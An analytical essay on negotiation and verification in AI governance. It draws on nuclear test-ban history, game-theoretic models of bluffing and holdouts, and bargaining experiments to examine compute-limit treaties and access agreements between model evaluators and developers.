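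Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Other governments could not be sure that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, and this uncertainty contributed to the 2003 invasion. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning would have misled an observer, because Iraq had a reason to keep inspectors out even if it had no weapons to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as nuclear agreements do, but this would be fair only if the state could safely accept the inspection.

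Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. Limits on battleships, including the ratio agreed in 1922, needed no inspectors because governments could monitor shipbuilding through espionage. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead states to risk an agreement with intensive verification even when they expect deception.

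Inspecting an AI data centre could expose many secrets, including the trained models and the code that produced them. The main reply to Coe and Vaynman's argument is that inspections can use confidential methods. If a device inside the data centre compares the chips' activity with the register and reports only whether they match, inspectors can detect cheating without seeing the model. In the example, this would keep the chance of detection at 50 per cent while cutting the value of what the rival learns from 12 to 5.

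The reply is sound in principle, but the methods it relies on need the most further work. Scher and Thiergart thought one such device could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips, but they expected most methods to take longer. The checks that governments could begin soonest rely on in-person visits to data centres. The draft treaty would begin with continuous physical access, and Scher and colleagues concede that its verification could leak sensitive information. Even with a confidential device, a rival would learn from a chip count how much computing power a country has, and might learn from a visit how to sabotage the building.

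### Comparing secret minimums

Cryptography can also let two parties compare numbers without showing them to each other. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao described how two millionaires could find out which was richer without either learning the other's wealth. An institute and a developer could use similar methods to learn whether a bargaining zone exists. If there were none, neither would have revealed its limit to the other or to the public.

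The method hides the entries but does not ensure that they are true. Suppose the program accepts two figures and sets the length of the test at the midpoint whenever they overlap. Both sides then have the same reasons to overstate as in the game of sealed offers, so the program will sometimes report no overlap when their true limits do overlap.

If the program reports only whether the figures overlap, and the parties then negotiate the length themselves, the institute can use the program to probe the developer's limit. If the institute enters 5 and the program reports an overlap, the institute knows that the developer can give at least 5 weeks, so it has no reason to accept less.

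Encryption doesn't remove Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit either, because somebody would still have to pay the subsidy that makes honesty worthwhile. A program can check an entry about chips against records that the chips have signed, but it has nothing to check a preference against. Cryptography can still replace a mediator's promise of secrecy, which would help governments that don't trust any available mediator.

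### The nuclear test-ban talks, 1958–63

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent five years negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and inspection was the main obstacle. In March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop testing if the other two would, and a moratorium began about seven months later. It lasted nearly three years without an agreed way to verify it, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). By mid-1961 American officials worried that the Soviets were secretly testing, according to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet Union openly resumed tests that September, and the United States followed within days.

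Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted teams to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, often said that three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying.

| Date | Inspections a year sought by the West | Inspections a year offered by Moscow |
|---|---|---|
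| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November–December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February–April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a partial ban | None |

By the figures in TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the gap between Moscow and the West shrank from 17 inspections in 1960 to about 4 in February 1963. On 15 April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), also described a deadlock over procedure. Moscow wanted to settle the number of inspections before the details of how they would work, and the West wanted the reverse.

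Increasing the number of inspections from three to seven would have made a real difference to the chance of catching a violation. Suppose that five of 60 unexplained tremors in a year were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 23 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site with three visits, 47 per cent with seven and 61 per cent with ten. Real inspectors would have chosen better than at random, but they might also have failed to recognise a test site.

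The Americans presented their proposed numbers of inspections as scientific. An Eisenhower-era statement, in an archive kept by the advocacy group ICAAD, rejected any quota "based on a purely political decision". Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that the earlier American figures were based on one inspection for every five unexplained tremors, which meant 12 inspections for 60 tremors and 20 for 100. In February 1963 William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 such tremors a year, which supported 8 to 10 inspections under Dean's rule.

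Better instruments and new research therefore explain much of the American retreat without assuming any bluffing. They don't explain the final step to 7, which was below what the rule required. Scientists on both sides could investigate the number of unexplained tremors, but the one-in-five ratio was a judgement about how much risk to accept.

Internal records show that American officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. On 6 February Foster told the director of the CIA that the official position was ten but that he personally thought six would be enough, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). At a meeting twelve days later, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested that either six or eight to ten would be enough to rule out a significant secret test, while the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, did not want to reopen the numbers,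 according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). Foster's six was one official's opinion, so it does not show that Washington misrepresented its minimum terms when it asked for seven.

At the same meeting, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, said that the Soviets would never go above five. If he and Foster were both right, no annual number of inspections was acceptable to both sides, and complete honesty would not have produced a deal. To get round this, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, proposed in his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* to keep Khrushchev's quota of three for the whole country and add a separate quota of two for the Kurile Islands, where many of the earthquakes occurred. He thought this would deter cheating about as well as a single quota of five. If the separate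 quota were three and also covered southern Kamchatka, he thought the deterrent would be about as strong as a single quota of six. Visits to remote islands would presumably also have revealed less about Soviet defences than visits to the heartland.

The two governments also disagreed about what Dean had offered. Khrushchev wrote in December 1962 that he would accept two or three inspections, believing Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, that the United States might accept two to four. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten.

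The Office of the Historian's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1* records the American version, as Foster gave it at Geneva. He said that Dean spoke of "a small number" of inspections on 30 October without giving a figure, then said 8 to 10 on 7 November. A Soviet diplomat afterwards repeated those numbers to Dean's aide, who confirmed them. Foster still conceded that there might have been a misunderstanding. The American accounts also differ in part from each other. Foster said that Kuznetsov had ruled out all inspections on 7 November, while Dean remembered him reading out a demand for no more than two or three.

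The Soviets may have exaggerated Dean's offer, since doing so would have put pressure on Washington to accept a low number of inspections. But they may also have believed their claim. Norman Cousins, an American editor who visited Moscow, told Rusk that a Soviet contact named Zhukov had said Khrushchev was convinced that three inspections would satisfy Washington. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Zhukov also attributed the low figure to Wiesner and said that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected it. A jointly approved written record of each meeting could have settled what Dean had said, but not how many inspections either government would really accept.

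When Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, arrived in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that in February American officials had interpreted a Soviet walkout from private talks as a tactic "to secure agreement on more favorable terms". The July withdrawal could have been the same tactic, but Harriman did not hold out to see whether it was. He turned at once to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which the three governments signed on 5 August. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections.

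The outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states mostly agree to limit what they can monitor from outside. But underground testing continued, and that same month American officials began preparing a series of tests with higher yields. A compute limit that covered only large, easily visible data centres could similarly push developers to spread their training across many small ones.

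## How repeated dealing changes the incentive to overstate

The test-ban negotiators met for five years, so each government could compare the other's latest demand with its earlier ones. Most parties to AI talks also expect to bargain with each other again, because the question of access comes up again with each new model. A negotiator who expects to return has a reason to be honest, since she will want to be believed next time, but she also has a reason to exaggerate, since whatever she accepts today may become the starting point for the next demand.

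### A reputation for honesty

The political scientist Anne Sartori argued in 2002 that states often tell the truth in disputes because a state caught bluffing finds it harder to use diplomacy afterwards. A state that openly gives way on matters it cares little about is more likely to be believed when it says something is vital. In the same year, Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith argued that a leader's statements are more credible when a reputation for bluffing attaches to her rather than to her country. Voters then have a reason to replace a leader caught bluffing, because her successor starts with a clean record, and the risk of losing office gives her more reason to be honest.

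Whether a party benefits from honesty depends on how much it values later rounds. Suppose a developer gains 2 by lying about its limit in this round of talks. Once the institute discovers the lie, it stops believing the developer, and the developer loses 1 in every later round. If the developer values the next round at a fraction *δ* of the present one, the round after that at *δ*², and so on, its later losses add up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*). The developer does at least as well by being honest if that sum is at least 2, which means *δ* must be at least 2/3.

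If the institute discovers only half of such lies, the expected loss halves and *δ* has to be at least 0.8. If it discovers one in ten, *δ* has to be above 0.95. Slow discovery matters less. If the institute discovers every lie but the losses begin only three rounds later, *δ* has to be at least about 0.77.

The value of *δ* depends on both patience and the chance of another round. A developer that discounts the future by only 3 per cent a round, but sees a 60 per cent chance of dealing with the institute again, has a *δ* of about 0.58. At that value, it gains by lying even if the institute always finds out.

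This reasoning applies better to false statements of fact than to false minimums. The institute seldom learns the developer's true limit and can usually see only whether the developer later accepts more than it said it could. A developer that says "at most 4 weeks" and never gives more gets the same record whether its true limit is 4 weeks or 6. Concern for its record discourages retreating more than it discourages lying. A developer that has already overstated its limit may even refuse a 5-week test it would have liked to accept, because accepting would make it look dishonest. Checks help here because they can expose a false cost figure even if the developer never retreats.

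### Rationing claims of high cost

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) showed how repetition can discourage lies that nobody can detect. Suppose an institute and a developer agree on rules for testing the next ten models. A test normally lasts 5 weeks, but the developer can shorten it to 3 by claiming that delay is unusually costly. Each week of delay costs the developer 1 unit for an ordinary model and 3 for a high-cost one, and on average three models in ten are high-cost.

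With no limit on pleas, the developer would plead high cost every time. A plea saves it 6 on a high-cost model but only 2 on an ordinary one, so if it can plead only three times, it does best to use its pleas on high-cost models. The institute therefore never has to check whether a plea is true.

The number of high-cost models will not always match the quota. If only two of the ten models are high-cost, the developer will use its last plea on an ordinary one. If four are, one genuine case will get no relief. When costs are independent from one model to the next, the number matches the quota of three only 27 per cent of the time, and on average about 1.1 of the ten tests have the wrong length. With 100 models and 30 pleas, an average of fewer than 4 of the 100 tests would have the wrong length.

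The general scheme works for any number of parties, with some adjustments for more than two. Each party has to report each of its possible valuations as often as the known probabilities imply, and the organiser treats the reports as true. In an example from Jackson and Sonnenschein, a seller's valuation is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability, and a buyer's is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Each must report each of their figures in exactly a fifth of the trades. The object is sold whenever the buyer's report is higher, at a price halfway between the two reports.

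Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies to a single trade, but the share of correct decisions approaches 100 per cent as the number of linked trades grows. *A note on linked bargaining* refines the method for two parties so that the loss shrinks exponentially. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, found that the original article set too tight a bound on the number of false reports. The theorem holds with a looser bound, and the share of false reports still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

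The result depends on these conditions:

- A party's valuations are independent from one decision to the next, and independent of the other parties' valuations.
- Everybody knows how often each valuation should occur.
- A party's total payoff is simply the sum of its payoffs from the separate decisions.
- There are many decisions of the same kind, and the parties report on all of them together.

Model tests would come one at a time, perhaps over several years, and costs could change during that time. If tougher competition raised the share of high-cost models from three in ten to six in ten, about half of the genuine cases would get no relief. If the share fell to one in ten, about two of the three pleas would be false. The parties could renegotiate the quota, but the developer would then gain by claiming that its costs had risen, which is the problem the quota was meant to solve. A developer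 that expected the next government to scrap the agreement would also use up its pleas early, whatever its costs.

### Why a longer future can make parties hold out

A party that admits it would accept weak terms can end up with worse ones in later negotiations. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The term comes from the study of Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year.

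For example, suppose the institute asks for 5 weeks and does not know whether the developer's limit is 4 weeks or 6. A developer with a limit of 6 would gain 1 week by accepting, but the institute would then know its limit and demand 6 weeks for every later model, leaving the developer with no further gain. If the developer refuses and the institute concludes that its limit is 4, the institute will ask for only 4 weeks in future, and the developer will gain 2 weeks each time. Refusing is therefore better for the developer if *δ* is above 1/3. This means that a high *δ* encourages the developer to hide a lax limit, although it encouraged honesty in the reputation example.

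An institute that understood the developer's motive to overstate its limit would stop treating a refusal as proof that the limit is strict, but it still wouldn't know the true limit. It could remove that motive by setting the length of the test for several models in advance, because it then couldn't use what it learned about the limit to demand longer tests later.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that longer agreements create a different problem, because they give states more reason to hold out over the terms. Earlier scholars had argued that a long future helps states cooperate, because a state that cheats loses more when its partner retaliates. Fearon accepted that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce. In his model, two states must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each deal favours a different state.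 The agreement begins only when one of them gives way. If it will last for decades, the better deal is worth a lot, and a state loses comparatively little by holding out another year for it.

In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal leaves a state 20 per cent better off than the worse one. If both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the standoff lasts a year on average, with a 63 per cent chance of ending within the first year. At 5 per cent, his formula gives an average of two years and a 39 per cent chance. These figures are for the equilibrium with the longest delays, and delays are shorter in the others.

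Fearon finds the same effect when only the state itself knows how much it loses by going without a deal. A state that loses less holds out longer, so waiting is a costly signal of strength. On his scale, losses run from 1 to 2. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state with a loss of 1.5 will wait up to about 4 years for the other to give way, and a state with a loss of 1.2 will wait up to about 11 years. Halving the discount rate doubles both figures.

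Fearon cites two suggestive historical cases. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967 only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely and that America's bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon takes this as evidence that Washington was holding out for better terms, and that fear of Soviet cheating was not the main obstacle to agreement.

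However, he concedes that leaders' discount rates are hard to measure, so his cases don't test whether a longer future causes longer standoffs. He also warns that studies of negotiations can overstate how much haggling obstructs agreement, because they miss the cases where states didn't bargain seriously since they expected any agreement to be unenforceable.

Having more than two parties can shorten a standoff, because the others may sign without the holdout. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to create a free trade area of their own. Such a threat works only against a state that the others can do without. A compute limit without the United States or China would achieve little, so neither has much reason to fear exclusion.

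A wider choice of deals might also make agreement quicker, but parties can still gain by seeming stubborn. In a model by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, each side thinks there is a small chance that the other will never move from its opening demand. Ordinary parties imitate the stubborn kind and wait for the other side to concede. Fearon notes that this result holds under almost any rules about who makes offers and when. A party keeps a reputation for toughness by not retreating, just as it keeps one for honesty, so an observer may not be able to tell which it is protecting.

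Bac and Raff (1997), in *A theory of trade concessions*, are more hopeful about patience. They model two countries with high tariffs. Each is either flexible or certain to keep its tariff high, and only the country itself knows which. If two flexible countries care enough about the future, both cut tariffs at once. The threat of losing later cooperation keeps tariffs so low that each country does at least as well when both cut as when only the other does.

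If the countries care less about the future, the outcome depends on what each believes about the other. Two flexible countries still cut tariffs immediately if each doubts that the other is flexible. If only one doubts this, it concedes alone because it sees little point in waiting. They delay only when both are impatient and each thinks the other will probably give in.

A country that lowers its tariff alone suffers something close to the ratchet effect. It has shown that it is flexible, so nobody believes its threat to restore the old tariff, and the other country can keep its own tariff high indefinitely. Bac and Raff list a tariff war between France and Italy that lasted from 1886 to 1898 and ended when Italy conceded unilaterally.

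Patience has different effects in the two models mainly because the parties have different deals to choose from. In Fearon's model, states choose between two lopsided deals, so patience makes winning more valuable. Countries in Bac and Raff's model can also choose a balanced deal, and patience makes that deal better. Repeated dealing should therefore help more when there is an obvious equal exchange, as when two institutes give each other the same kinds of test results. It should help less in talks over a compute limit, where every change in the ratio benefits one country at the other's expense.

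### Experiments with repeated rounds

A reputation for honesty is worth protecting only if people punish liars, and they may lose something by doing so. Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) studied this in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, where 110 pairs of business students bargained anonymously by computer over four sums of money between $13 and $47. In each round, one student proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. A rejection left the proposer with nothing and the responder with an outside option of $1 to $5. In some pairs only the proposer knew the sum, and in some only the responder knew the outside option. Both students could send messages about these amounts.

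Proposers were deceptive in 13.6 per cent of rounds and responders in 13.9 per cent. Most of the proposers' deceptions were outright lies about the sum, while most of the responders' were vaguer, such as calling a small outside option large.

After the second round, the experimenters told some of the responders how large the sums had really been. Responders who learned that they had been deceived accepted only 36 per cent of offers in the third round, compared with about 80 per cent among those who had been deceived but had not found out. The exposed proposers were no less generous, offering half of the sum on average, compared with 45 per cent from deceptive proposers who had not been exposed. Retaliation also cost the responders money. Those who knew of the deception earned an average of $6.45 in that round, compared with $11.05 for those who had not discovered it.

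By a rough calculation from these averages, exposure cost a proposer about $6.60 in the third round. Keeping the sum secret had saved proposers only about $3 in the $47 round, whether or not they lied. If those figures were typical, one later round might make honesty more profitable when exposure was certain. But they come from only 11 exposed proposers.

The experiment is better evidence that people retaliate than that the prospect of retaliation makes them honest. The students expected only two rounds, so they had no reason to be honest in those rounds for the sake of the third and fourth. Deception fell from 79 instances in the first two rounds to 42 in the last two, but the sums were also smaller by then.

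Negotiators can also benefit from a reputation for getting good terms. In 1983 Alvin Roth and Françoise Schoumaker reported an experiment in which players first faced programmed opponents that let some of them win larger shares than others. Later opponents could see each player's past results, and players with a history of favourable deals tended to keep getting them. Practice can reduce overstatement even when reputation plays no part, as it did among Parco and Murphy's sellers, whose partners were anonymous.

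### Repeated dealing in AI talks

Talks over access to models recur quickly. Apollo's researchers, for example, are to spend four months inside OpenAI, so similar agreements could come up for renewal three times a year. A developer that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would value each renewal at about 97 per cent of the one before. If it saw a one-in-five chance of not dealing with the same evaluator again, the figure would fall to 77 per cent. With the invented payoffs used earlier, the developer would do best to be honest if the evaluator discovered every lie about the developer's limit, because the threshold for honesty is then two-thirds. If the evaluator discovered only half of the lies, the threshold would be 80 per cent, and the developer would do best to lie.

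The evaluator would probably discover far fewer than half of a developer's overstatements. Only a few executives know the developer's true limit, and even an evaluator who works in the building may never see what they wrote about the negotiations. A developer that retreats from a stated limit can also usually point to a change in circumstances, because a new model, competitor or law can arrive within a few months. The autumn 2026 agreements are too recent to show whether evaluators will remember and punish overstatement.

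Rapid change weakens the ratchet effect too, because what an institute learned about the acceptable delay for one model may not apply to the next. Redaction rights and access to staff depend less on the model, so a concession on those is more likely to become permanent. Other evaluators can also ask for the same terms if the agreement is public. A developer therefore has more reason to overstate its limits on publication than its limits on the length of a test.

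Repeated dealing is less likely to keep governments honest in talks over a compute limit. The talks would probably be less frequent, and the leaders would change. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his personal reputation would then be of little use to the US government. The internal records that revealed American officials' views on test-ban inspections became public decades later, too late to affect the careers of most of those involved. Shifts in the AI race would also change each government's true minimum terms, so an observer could seldom tell a sincere change of position from an abandoned bluff. A limit meant to last for many years would give both governments a strong reason to hold out for a better ratio.

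A limit that expired after a year would make winning any one negotiation less valuable. But if both governments expected renewal talks to start from the first ratio, they might fight over it almost as hard as over a permanent one.

Repetition looks more useful in routine testing, where one institute deals with one developer over many models. The two could fix the length of the test for the next ten models, allow a set number of claims of unusually high cost, and check a few of these at random in case costs had drifted. Fixing the length would remove the developer's fear that being flexible now would lead to longer tests later. By Fearon's reasoning, the two sides would bargain harder over a ten-model agreement than over a single test. They could limit the bargaining by starting from a length that other institutes and developers already use.
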